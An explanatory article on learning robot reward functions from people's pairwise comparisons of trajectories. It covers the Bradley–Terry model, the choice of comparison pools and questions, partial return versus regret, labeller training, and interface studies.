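# Pairwise trajectory comparison as a source of human preference data for robots, and how the labels go wrong

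## How comparing two robot trajectories produces training data

In pairwise trajectory comparison, a person watches two recordings of a robot attempting a task and picks the better one. Researchers collect hundreds or thousands of these choices, fit a scoring function that predicts them, and train the robot to behave in ways that score highly. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers of language models use it too. In robotics, it suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but would struggle to define it or perform it themselves.

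Two recordings might show a robot arm moving a can from a table to a shelf. In one, the arm finishes in five seconds but knocks over another can. In the other, it takes ten seconds and touches nothing else. Most people could quickly say which behavior they would prefer in their kitchen, though they might not all agree.

Each recording shows a *trajectory*, the full record of the robot's states and actions during one attempt. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as the two seconds around the collision. A *feature* is a measurable property of the trajectory, such as its duration or the number of cans that fell. A *reward* is a number assigned to a single step, and the *return* of a trajectory or segment is the sum of its rewards. The robot's *policy* is the rule that determines its actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase returns.

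The obvious way to supply rewards is for a designer to write them down. Suppose the designer awards 5 points for delivering the can and subtracts 0.1 for every second and 1.5 for every can that falls. The slow trajectory then has a return of 4 and the fast one a return of 3. If the penalty for a fallen can were only 0.4, the fast trajectory would have the higher return, 4.1 against 4. The right penalty depends on what is in the can and who has to clean up the spill, and every further feature needs its own weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and warns that a simple reward function that roughly captures the intention will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

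### Why people compare

A person could instead steer the arm by remote control and let the robot imitate the result. This works when the person can do the task well while controlling the robot, but often they can't. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, attributes the poor quality of many demonstrations to awkward remote controls, robots with many joints, and the limits of human attention. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, add that people find aggressive driving hard to demonstrate. Judging two attempts at such a manoeuvre is much easier for them than demonstrating it.

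Scoring trajectories out of ten requires the labeller to keep the scale in mind, although a score seems to hold more information than a choice between two. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological work in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and made them more consistently. One reason is that an absolute scale drifts in working memory, so a seven at the start of a session may not mean the same as a seven at the end.

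Christiano and colleagues also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In a separate test, they replaced the human with a program that knew the true rewards, and fitted one reward model to its comparisons and another to the exact returns. The comparisons worked much better on simulated robot tasks, probably because the returns there varied so widely in size. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. The program never misjudged anything, so this test is evidence about how to fit reward models, not about whether people compare more reliably than they score.

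### From an answer to a return

A *label* is the recorded answer to one pair: first, second or, where the researchers allow it, a tie. To learn from labels one needs a theory of how they come about. Nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It makes the chance of preferring an option depend on the difference between two scores. For robots the scores are usually returns, although there are rival models of what people judge when they look at a segment. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two trajectories, then

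$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1}+e^{G_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}$$

If two trajectories have equal returns, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. As the gap widens, the probability that the higher-return trajectory is preferred rises towards 1. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

The *reward model* is a function, nowadays usually a neural network, that assigns the rewards. It starts out with arbitrary ones. For each labelled pair the training program adds up the two returns, turns them into a probability and computes the cross-entropy loss,

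$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(1 \succ 2) + (1-y)\log\big(1-P(1 \succ 2)\big)\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the labeller chose the first trajectory, 0 for the second and one half for a tie. It then changes the network's parameters so as to lower the total loss over all pairs.

The slow trajectory's return of 4 exceeds the fast one's return of 3 by 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the slow trajectory is 0.73. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller prefers the fast one, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. A reward model that assigns a probability of one half to every pair has a loss of 0.69 on each, which is a useful baseline for reported losses.

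Yes-or-no answers can also determine the size of the gap between the two returns. In the example, a label that agrees with the model's prediction pushes the returns apart with a strength of 0.27, the probability the model gave to the other answer. A label that disagrees pulls them together with a strength of 0.73. If people choose the slow trajectory in 73 out of 100 such pairs, these effects cancel and the gap stays at 1. The size of the gap therefore depends on how often people disagree. If they never disagree, nothing in the loss stops the gap from growing forever.

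Christiano and colleagues dealt with this partly by penalising large weights in the network and partly by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted chance of any answer never falls below 5%, so one careless click adds at most 3.0 to the loss. With the plain formula, a label that contradicts a gap of 10 would add about 10.

The labeller never mentions the fallen can. The label applies to the whole recording, so which steps were responsible has to be learned by contrast across many pairs. If recordings in which a can falls keep losing comparisons, the easiest way to lower the training loss is to give low rewards to the steps at which cans fall. Any other feature that correlates with falling cans, such as speed, can be penalised too.

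The formula uses only the difference between returns, so returns of 104 and 103 fit the labels exactly as well as 4 and 3. The labels therefore determine returns only up to an added constant, and collecting more of them won't reveal whether a return of 4 is good. Two bad trajectories can get the same label as two excellent ones. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before training on them.

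Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves the predicted preference unchanged only if the two trajectories are the same length. Otherwise the longer one gains more, so a ten-second trajectory gains twice as much as a five-second one.

Even the size of the gaps depends on an assumption about noise. Bewley and colleagues divide the gap in the formula by a "temperature", which represents how erratic people are. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5, but 0.62 at a temperature of 2. Someone who distrusts all such assumptions can keep only the order. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes rewards from human preferences as identifiable only up to monotone transformations, meaning any rescaling that preserves the order.

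Each comparison also provides little information. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit. It carries a full bit only when both answers were equally likely beforehand. The maximum is 0.84 bits for the pair with returns of 4 and 3, and 0.08 bits for a pair whose answer the reward model already predicts with 99% confidence. Putting 100 trajectories into a complete order takes at least 525 answers, even from a labeller who never errs. A reward model doesn't need a complete order, because what it learns about falling cans from one pair carries over to others. Still, the small amount of information in each answer explains why these projects need so many labels and why researchers put so much effort into choosing pairs. The pairs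 that could in theory provide the most information are often the close ones, which the same paper notes people struggle to answer consistently.

### The loop, and where it came from

A reward model is only an intermediate product. In the arrangement that Christiano and colleagues made standard, the work goes round in a loop:

1. The current policy runs the robot, or a simulated one, and produces new trajectories.
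2. A program picks pairs from these, and labellers judge them.
3. The reward model trains on all the labels so far.
4. The policy trains to increase the returns that the reward model assigns, and the improved policy goes back to step 1.

The process returns to step 1 because, as the policy improves, the robot gets into situations that no labeller has judged, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the beginning, performance was poor. In the video game Pong, a policy trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. For the arm and the can, labels on clumsy early attempts would provide little information about the subtler mistakes a skilled arm can make.

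Riad Akrour and colleagues used comparisons in 2012 on control problems with four degrees of freedom. Two papers from the summer of 2017 shaped the field as it is today, and they took opposite approaches to the shortage of information.

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, labellers compared trajectory segments lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds over each answer. Policies trained with 700 labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true rewards on a set of simulated robot tasks. With 900 labels and less than an hour of human time, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function. The researchers labelled the backflips themselves, so that result is weaker evidence about hired labellers. On the standard tasks, where contractors did most of the labelling, human labels ranged from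 half as efficient as labels generated from the true reward to equally efficient.

Sadigh and colleagues found a way to learn more from each answer. They learned a linear reward, which gives each feature a weight, such as a penalty for every second of delay or every fallen can. Each answer is evidence against some of the possible sets of weights. For instance, if a labeller prefers a trajectory that takes five seconds longer but avoids knocking over a can, that counts against every set that penalizes a fallen can less than five seconds of delay. Their program constructed each new pair so that either answer would eliminate as many of the remaining sets as possible. In a driving simulation, this reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct their questions, and the group went on to a study with real people.

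### What people use the labels for now

Two trajectories can be hard to rank overall when each is better in a different way. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with a real robot arm trained to fold shorts, set a table, put a cube in a bowl and move toast to a plate with a spatula. With the toast, one trajectory might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Labellers had no good answer when asked which was better overall. The researchers let them judge qualities such as speed, hygiene and care separately, and collected 1,477 labels from 295 pairs of toast recordings. A labeller who watches a pair of videos once can therefore give about five judgements, instead of the single bit from one overall comparison.

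Across the four real tasks, the resulting policies outperformed the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points. One of the rival methods used a single overall label. The advantage was smaller in a simulated task of sorting objects into containers, where separate labels gave a success rate of 84% and the same number of overall labels gave 79%, a difference within the margin of error. A single overall question seems good enough for some tasks but not for others.

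Very small sets of labels can also help if other sources supply the remaining information. For *CLIFT* (2026), a project that adapts Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device model to humanoid robots, one expert judged 100 pairs. A model that handles both images and text then proposed rewards for every step of the labelled recordings, and the team kept proposals that agreed with the expert's answers. A hundred answers carry at most a hundred bits, so most of the detail in those rewards must come from the model that proposed them.

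In *CHOP*, a study of robot navigation, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) started from recordings of robots that people had driven by remote control. They suspected that the drivers had often not taken the best available path. For each of 187,920 camera images, they drew four possible paths: the one the robot had taken, two rotated copies of it, and one that followed a labeller's hint to keep left or right. Four paths make six pairs, so the images yielded over 1.1 million comparisons. Each scene was judged by two of the eight labellers, who agreed 79.3% of the time.

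The reward model trained on these labels picked the preferred path in 83.0% of pairs it had not seen, with a loss of 0.45, compared with 0.69 for guessing. That is about as well as one labeller predicts another, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers dropped the answers "both bad" and "no preference" before training. Training three existing navigation policies to imitate the winning path cut near-collisions on recorded data by an average of 49.7%, compared with training them on the drivers' paths. Training them with the reward model instead cut near-collisions by 53.1%, so most of the benefit came from having the comparisons, and the reward model added a little.

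On a real four-legged robot, the share of runs that reached the goal rose by 28.9 and 35.6 percentage points respectively, but there were only five runs for each combination of policy, training method and scene. Seneviratne and colleagues collected labels once instead of repeating the loop, and a penalty for straying from the original policy kept the robot near situations that the labels covered. Their labellers also judged lines on a still picture rather than recordings of a robot following them.

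Preference labels can also rank finished policies without training anything. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven institutions chose their own tasks and ran two policies one after the other on the same robot arm, from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policy was which. *RoboArena* ranked seven policies from 612 such comparisons, again using the Bradley–Terry model, but with a single score for each policy in place of a return.

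The limit of one bit per answer matters far less here, because there are only seven scores to estimate, and about 100 comparisons already gave a good ranking. The harder problem was that a very easy or very hard task makes any two policies look alike. An extended version of the formula that accounts for task difficulty matched an exhaustive evaluation more closely than the plain one did. The study also has some of the best evidence for comparing policies rather than scoring them separately. Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved more swiftly or confidently.

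Some groups now do without human labels. Liang and colleagues, who say that human preference labels on robot trajectories are scarce, built their pairs automatically from a collection of over a million trajectories. They paired successful attempts with failed ones, and ordinary videos with copies that run partly backwards. These pairs teach a reward model to recognise progress on the task. They don't help much in deciding how much a fallen can should count against an attempt when both attempts put the right can on the shelf, so people still have to judge that.

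### What the labeller has to get right

The Bradley–Terry model tolerates many random labelling mistakes. When two trajectories have returns of 4 and 3, it predicts that people will pick the lower one 27% of the time, and these mistakes cancel out over enough pairs. The model can't correct for systematic mistakes. If labellers consistently miss the second can falling over, their labels will favour the fast trajectory. The reward model will fit those labels well without learning a penalty for fallen cans, so the loss won't reveal the problem.

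Training a robot on these labels therefore assumes three things about the labeller. The first is that the labeller notices what matters, but someone watching the gripper may not notice a can toppling beside it in plain view. The second is that the labeller can see what matters, which fails if the can falls outside the picture or if the arm squeezes too hard, since video does not record force. The third is that the labeller judges the last pair as carefully as the first, which is hard for anyone several hundred pairs into a session.

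## Choosing the trajectories, the question and the possible answers

Before anyone labels a pair, the researchers decide which recordings to use, how much of each to show, what to ask and which answers to allow. A bad decision is hard to correct later, because more labels collected the same way will have the same flaw.

### A pool with failures in it

A reward model can learn about a feature from labels only if some pairs differ in that feature. If no can falls over in any of the recordings, for example, the penalty for a fallen can cancels out of the difference between the two returns in every pair. The reward model then makes the same predictions whatever the penalty is, so fitting the labels does not change it. A robot trained on these rewards could knock over cans to save time without losing any reward.

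Many pools lack failed attempts because most public robot datasets consist of demonstrations for imitation, and the people who compile them filter out the failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue for keeping them. They tested three reward models on recordings from *RoboArena*, where human evaluators had scored every attempt. One model had trained on successful demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them, another was OpenAI's GPT-5 with instructions to estimate progress, and the third was a vision-language model tuned to predict progress. On pick-and-place tasks, the models put 72% to 77% of pairs in the same order as the evaluators, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s on pouring and on turning objects to a new position, and to between 52% and 62% on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

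The models' rewards were mostly too high. In one recording, a two-armed robot lifts a lid and must put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models keep giving high rewards. In another, nuts spill beside the plate while the rewards from two of the models keep rising.

This fits the theory that the models had seen too little bad behaviour, but tool use may also be harder to judge from video. Tian and colleagues therefore gave the GPT-5 model examples of failures. Written descriptions alone made little difference, but descriptions with video improved agreement by about 8% on the simpler tasks. Adding step-by-step rewards for the failed attempts improved it by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. All the examples were failures, so we can't tell whether good examples would have helped as much. The step-by-step rewards also depended partly on human judgement,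 because the team generated ten versions and kept one that agreed with the evaluators' preference. This is less of a problem for anyone collecting labels, who will have human judgements of the failures anyway.

Every failure has to happen on a real robot, which takes time and can break things, and no collection will cover all the ways of failing. Tian and colleagues argue that estimating where the reward model is uncertain, and being careful there, is not an easy substitute, because with only good behaviour to go on it is extremely hard to estimate how often the model wrongly gives bad behaviour a high score. Their suggestion that takes the least extra work is to keep the failures that already happen during debugging and routine operation. The most useful are those that look like progress, such as an attempt that gets the can onto the shelf after knocking over another can. A recording of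 an arm that never moves is much less useful, because almost any reward model would rank it last.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) deliberately mixed good and bad behaviour in *PAWS*. For each simulated task, they saved copies of a policy throughout its training, picked four that ranged from poor to good, and drew equally from each. Some earlier projects had added random noise to an expert's actions. Taranovic and colleagues doubt that this resembles low skill, because a clumsy operator tends to be clumsy for the whole attempt rather than at random moments.

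A pool can also lack attempts that end early, which is easier to miss. Labels on equally long segments can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, yet if that constant is large enough to make the reward for every step positive, the robot maximises its total reward by never finishing. Determining the constant requires labels on pairs in which one segment reaches the end of the task and stops while the other carries on. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The learned rewards were often poor even though the labellers answered much as intended. They then added 50 program-labelled pairs in which one segment reached the goal early, and the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often, whatever the size of the dataset.

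### Whole trajectories or segments

A whole trajectory shows how the attempt turned out, which is often what people care about most. It also takes longer to watch, and its label covers more steps. A label on a 64-step recording gives the reward model some information about the sum of 64 rewards, but that sum can be divided among the steps in infinitely many ways.

Taranovic and colleagues compared two ways of weighting actions when training policies on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door and inserting a peg. The policies learned to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. Each action's weight came either from its own learned score or from the total score of its segment, which is closer to what the labels compared. With 500 labels generated by a program, policies trained with individual scores succeeded 63% or 67% of the time, depending on the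 type of network, while policies trained with segment totals succeeded 78% of the time.

With individual scores, performance dropped sharply once segments were longer than one step, and most of the drop came by about 16 steps. But a person can't judge a single step, because it gives too little context. The test kept the total number of steps equal by using 20,000 pairs of 32-step segments against 10,000 pairs of 64-step ones. Shorter segments therefore came with more labels, so the results don't show which length makes the best use of a labeller's time. The pool of recordings also favoured segment totals, because each recording came from a policy that was about equally good or bad throughout. If a segment mixes excellent and terrible actions, giving them all the same weight is a mistake.

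Ten people also labelled 50 pairs each for two of the tasks. The success rate for opening a door was 86% with segment totals and 77% with the best other method. For pressing a button, the rates were 57% and 55%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Another disadvantage of segments is that the two segments in a pair may come from different stages of the task. If one shows the arm reaching for the toast and the other shows it lowering the toast onto the plate, it's hard to say what a preference between them would mean. Torne and colleagues showed labellers whole trajectories partly for this reason. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept short segments in most of their experiments but started both from the same position, so that any difference came from what happened afterwards.

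A trajectory segment ends before the robot's actions have had their full effect. The labeller has to decide whether to count what would probably have happened next, and the program that learns from the label relies on an assumption about which choice the labeller made.

### Three meanings of "better"

Researchers usually assume that people compare only the rewards within the segments. They call the return of a segment its *partial return*, to stress that the rest of the attempt is missing. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show how odd this assumption can be. Suppose one recording shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash. In another, a car escapes the same kind of crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within its recording, so the car that is about to crash has the higher partial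 return.

Knox and colleagues propose *regret* instead, which measures how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best available ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the *change in expected return* as a third possibility. It compares the robot's prospects at the end of the segment, plus whatever it earned on the way, with its prospects at the start. For a segment $\sigma$ with states $s_0$ to $s_n$, actions $a_t$ and rewards $r_t$, the three quantities are

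$$\text{partial return}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$$\text{change in expected return}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t+V^*(s_n)-V^*(s_0)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in that state and acting optimally afterwards. Each quantity can replace the return in the Bradley–Terry formula, with a minus sign for regret because lower regret is better.

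For example, a delivery vehicle on a grid loses 1 point for every step, gains 1 for every coin and gains 50 on reaching a goal six steps away. From the start it can expect 50 − 6 = 44 points at best. In one segment it takes three steps towards the goal, which costs 3 points and leaves it with a best possible 47 to come. The total is still 44, so the regret is 0. In the other segment it takes three steps away from the goal and picks up two coins. Its partial return is −1, which is better than −3. But it is now nine steps from the goal and can expect only 41 more points, for a total of 40 and a regret of 4. (This assumes that it can collect each coin only once and that there are no others.)

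If people judge by partial return, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 88% of them will choose the detour. If they judge by regret, it predicts that 98% will choose the direct route. Suppose they judge by regret, but the program assumes partial return and its reward function has only two parts, a penalty per step and a value per coin. Both segments contain three steps, so the step penalties cancel out. The program can then fit the labels only by giving coins a negative value, even though the labellers like coins and just didn't think these two were worth the detour.

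Regret and the change in expected return differ only in sign when nothing depends on chance, but they can conflict when something does. One example is the arm that earns 5 points for getting a can onto the shelf and loses 0.1 per second. Carrying the can carefully takes ten seconds and always works, for a return of 4. Throwing it takes one second and works one time in ten; otherwise the can lands on the floor and the attempt is over. The expected return of a throw is therefore 0.4, and its regret is 3.6 whether or not the can lands on the shelf. However, a recording of a successful throw has a return of 4.9.

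| Recording | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps towards the goal | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-step detour with two coins | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| Careful carry | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lucky throw | 4.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Labellers will choose the lucky throw if they judge outcomes and the careful carry if they judge decisions. The recording doesn't show that the throw usually fails, so a labeller who wants to judge decisions needs to learn that from another source.

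The three quantities rank two recordings the same way when both recordings start from the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Showing whole attempts from matched starting positions therefore avoids much of the disagreement between them, but it makes the videos longer.

Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's labels better than partial return did in a grid-world delivery game, and that assuming labels follow regret led to better policies. They also proved that unlimited labels based on regret would identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, while labels based on partial return might not. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. That assumption may hold for a small grid, but it is less safe for a robot arm whose abilities the labeller doesn't know.

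### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit a chosen preference model, rather than switching to the model that fits people best. They used a similar delivery game, in which reaching the goal earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. All participants learned the point values by driving the vehicle around practice maps, and then labelled pairs of short paths. Because the researchers knew these values, they could compute what each preference model predicted for every pair.

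In one experiment, the screen showed participants the partial return or the regret of each path, but nobody told them to use these numbers. In another, participants learned to calculate one of the quantities, read a worked example and labelled 18 practice pairs, 12 of them with feedback. In a follow-up, people received the same training, then labelled paths in an unfamiliar game with a spaceship, asteroids and different point values. The lightest intervention changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage them to judge by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage them to judge by regret. The researchers repeated this in a version of the game with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, where they also tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?",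 to encourage participants to judge by the change in expected return.

The table gives the share of labels that matched the target model's choice.

| Intervention | Target | People, treated/control | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39/42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43/42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
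| Training | Regret | 10/10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9/9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9/9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Changing the question, with chance | Change in expected return | 10/10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Changing the question, with chance | Regret | 10/10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

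Showing labelers the quantities worked well, but it is only a proof of concept, because anyone who can calculate them already has the reward function and doesn't need labels. Training labelers worked for both models in the original game, but only the training in partial return carried over to the new game.

The researchers blame fatigue for that failure. The people who had learned about regret found it harder to stay focused and rated themselves worse at working out the quantity. But they rated the difficulty at 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7, which doesn't suggest exhaustion. The researchers also mention that there was less room to improve, because untrained people's choices already agreed with regret 73% of the time.

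In the original game, rewording the question raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points but had no significant effect on agreement with regret. In the game with tunnels, it had no significant effect on agreement with either target. The question meant to encourage the change in expected return shifted answers significantly, but towards regret. The researchers had chosen the wordings for the original game by a vote among themselves, and it's evidently hard to guess how people will read a question.

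All this evidence comes from small groups. The significance tests use the number of labels rather than the number of people, and in the training and question experiments each group had up to 500 labels from nine or ten people. The researchers also excluded participants who failed a comprehension test or preferred a path that ended at a sheep. This removed 33 of 60 people from the first question experiment and 19 of 49 from the training experiment. The training experiment lost 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

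People with no special training gave preferences that matched regret better than partial return in all four experiments that compared them. Most programs that learn from human preferences about robots still assume partial return. According to earlier work cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, fitting a partial-return model to labels based on regret produces numbers that measure how far each action falls short of the best one. The damage may be limited, because a robot that follows those numbers can still behave well even though they aren't the rewards the program was meant to learn.

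### Measuring preferences or dictating them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend training people to give the answers that a program expects, which can sound a bit like cheating. They say the training leaves people's underlying rewards alone and changes only how people turn them into an answer. Similarly, a survey about income has to say whether it means before or after tax, and saying so doesn't change what the respondent earns. If a program assumes that labels concern only what happens before the recording stops, it seems fair to tell the labellers.

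The training makes this defence harder to accept. The trainers told one group that the better path is always the one with the higher "score so far" and corrected them when they answered otherwise. In the labelling session, this group had to say which path had the highest score so far, which is a question of arithmetic, instead of answering a question about preference. Afterwards the participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret.

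Labels that people only half agree with may still be useful for training. Once a robot has learned the values of a coin and the goal, it can work out that the detour is a mistake. If labellers mark the detour down but the program assumes they are judging partial return (the score so far), it will value the coins too low. Judging by the score so far is less natural, but the program interprets those answers correctly.

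The experiments can't settle this because all the participants had learned the same point values, whereas in real work the labellers are supposed to supply the values. One way to check an instruction is to ask whether two people with different values could both follow it and still disagree. "Judge only what happens before the recording stops" passes, since one person may still mind a fallen can more than another. "Choose the attempt with fewer fallen cans" fails because it tells labellers what to value, which their labels should reveal. Practice pairs with feedback need the same check. A fair pair might show identical behaviour, except that one recording ends with the arm about to hit a can. Anyone who follows the first instruction will call the two equal, however much they mind fallen cans.

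### Ties, skips, scores and reasons

Forcing labellers to choose guarantees a label for every pair, but when they see no difference they have to guess. If the program randomly chooses which recording appears on the left, a habit of picking the left one when in doubt becomes random noise, which the Bradley–Terry model allows for.

Torne and colleagues let labellers declare ties, then discarded them. Discarding ties exaggerates the gaps between returns. Suppose that, of 100 people judging the same pair, 40 choose the first recording, 20 choose the second and 40 call it a tie. If each tie counts as half a vote for each recording, the first gets 60% and the gap is 0.41. Without the ties, it gets 67% and the gap is 0.69.

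Stretching all the gaps equally would do little harm, but deleting ties also removes evidence about which differences don't matter. If labellers keep calling two trajectories equal when they differ only in arm height, the reward model should learn from those ties to ignore height.

"Equally good" is a judgement about the robot, while "can't tell" may mean that the video was unclear. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded only the "can't tell" answers. Training made people more confident. The untrained group chose "can't tell" for 27 of 500 pairs, and the group trained in partial return chose it for 3.

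In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) used people's comparisons to determine how much weight a simulated robot searching homes for objects gives to aims such as speed, exploration and safety. People could skip pairs of trajectories they couldn't tell apart, which saves time but doesn't record why they skipped them. The team also had people compare groups of trajectories, with each group produced using a different set of weights. It's easier to see that a robot is careful from several recordings than from one, and in their evaluation with people, group comparisons were 17.8% more effective than ordinary pairs, though each answer required watching more videos.

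The *RoboArena* evaluators scored every attempt from 0 to 100, said which of two they preferred and wrote a short reason. Scores can drift over a session, but they indicate how good each attempt was, which a preference doesn't. Attempts with scores of 5 and 10 might get the same preference label as attempts with scores of 90 and 95, even though both attempts in the first pair were bad. A project could therefore use the preferences to rank attempts and keep the scores as a rough check on how good they were.

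Asking for reasons can also change how carefully people look. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt scenes from robot videos in simulation, ran six policies in them and collected 8,749 comparisons from paid online workers. (*RoboArena* is a separate project that used real robots.) The workers first had to judge at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly. Before choosing a robot or declaring a tie on each later pair, they had to describe what both robots had done.

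Jangir and colleagues report that requiring workers to describe both attempts in writing made the labels more accurate, but they give no figure, so readers can't tell whether the gain was worth the extra time. The claim is plausible because workers have to watch both attempts to describe them. But a worker who describes an attempt may still miss a can falling over at the edge of the picture.

### A separate answer for each criterion

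Written reasons are hard to turn into rewards. Torne and colleagues, whose robot folded shorts and moved toast with a spatula, had labellers name the criteria and then choose between the recordings on each one. Each pair of toast recordings received roughly five labels, and labellers used 41 different criterion names across all the pairs. A single reward model takes the criterion's name as input along with the video, so what it learns about "speed" can also help with "fast". The policy then trains on all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with their scores for the main criteria attached as text. When the robot is deployed, the operator asks for high scores.

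Each label took a little over half as long as a single overall preference because the labeller gave several labels per viewing. At that rate, five labels for one pair take about 2.7 times as long as one overall preference, so a labeller gives more answers per hour but covers fewer pairs.

The table shows success rates from 20 runs per method on each task. The overall-preference policies had about as many labels as the others, except on the shorts. The method in the last column imitates the original demonstrations and later successful attempts, without using preferences.

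| Task | Separate criteria | One overall preference | Imitating successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Moving toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in the right bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The advantage of 38 percentage points is therefore over imitation, the next best method. The advantage over overall preferences is 41 points. However, with only twenty runs, chance could affect these results a lot. On the cube task, policies trained on overall preferences succeeded 43% of the time with about 250 labels but only 19% with 800.

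It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from letting people choose their own criteria. People chose their own for the toast, but the researchers fixed the criteria in advance for the other three tasks. With a fixed list, labellers also know what to look at, which may be a large part of the benefit. For the shorts, matching the number of labels would have cost too much, so the researchers collected 1,336 overall preferences for the comparison and made sure these took more labelling time than the separate criteria had.

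The method used to train the policy on the labels also matters, and in the simulated sorting task it made far more difference than the form of the answer. Separate labels did only slightly better than overall ones. But when the researchers kept the same type of reward model, averaged its scores and used the average to weight the training examples, success fell from 84% to 18%.

Separate answers also don't show how the labeller weighs one criterion against another. A labeller who prefers the slow, careful attempt to the fast one with a fallen can has judged that avoiding the damage matters more than saving the time. If the labeller only marks one attempt as faster and the other as more careful, somebody else must decide how much each criterion counts. In this method the operator decides, by choosing which scores to ask for. A team that wants the labellers to decide could also ask for an overall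 preference, which adds only one question about videos they have already watched.

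## Running the labelling session: an interface study with 42 labellers

The usual screen for comparing trajectories shows two videos side by side. The labeller plays them, picks one with a button or an arrow key, and the next pair appears. Christiano and colleagues used this layout in 2017. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) built a version of it to find out what labellers struggle with, then designed a more elaborate screen and compared the two screens in a study with 42 labellers.

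Labelling with the plain screen is demanding. In that comparison, people using it judged 115 pairs in 22.5 minutes on average, or one pair about every 12 seconds. The recordings lasted up to eight seconds, and in the time left the labeller had to work out how the two attempts differed, decide which differences mattered and choose.

### How the screen affects the answers

Labellers have to divide their attention when two videos play at once, or remember the first video when the second plays after it. In *Improving through Interaction* (2026), people ranked three movements of a robot arm at a time, and a pilot study showed that they needed a way to look back at movements they had already seen.

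The order in which people see the options can also bias their choice. In *Human–AI collaboration*, people chose between two AI agents. They leaned towards the first agent if they filled in a questionnaire before choosing, and towards the most recent one if they chose before filling it in. What they valued in an agent hardly changed. Randomising the order helps with this, as it does with a habit of picking the left-hand video.

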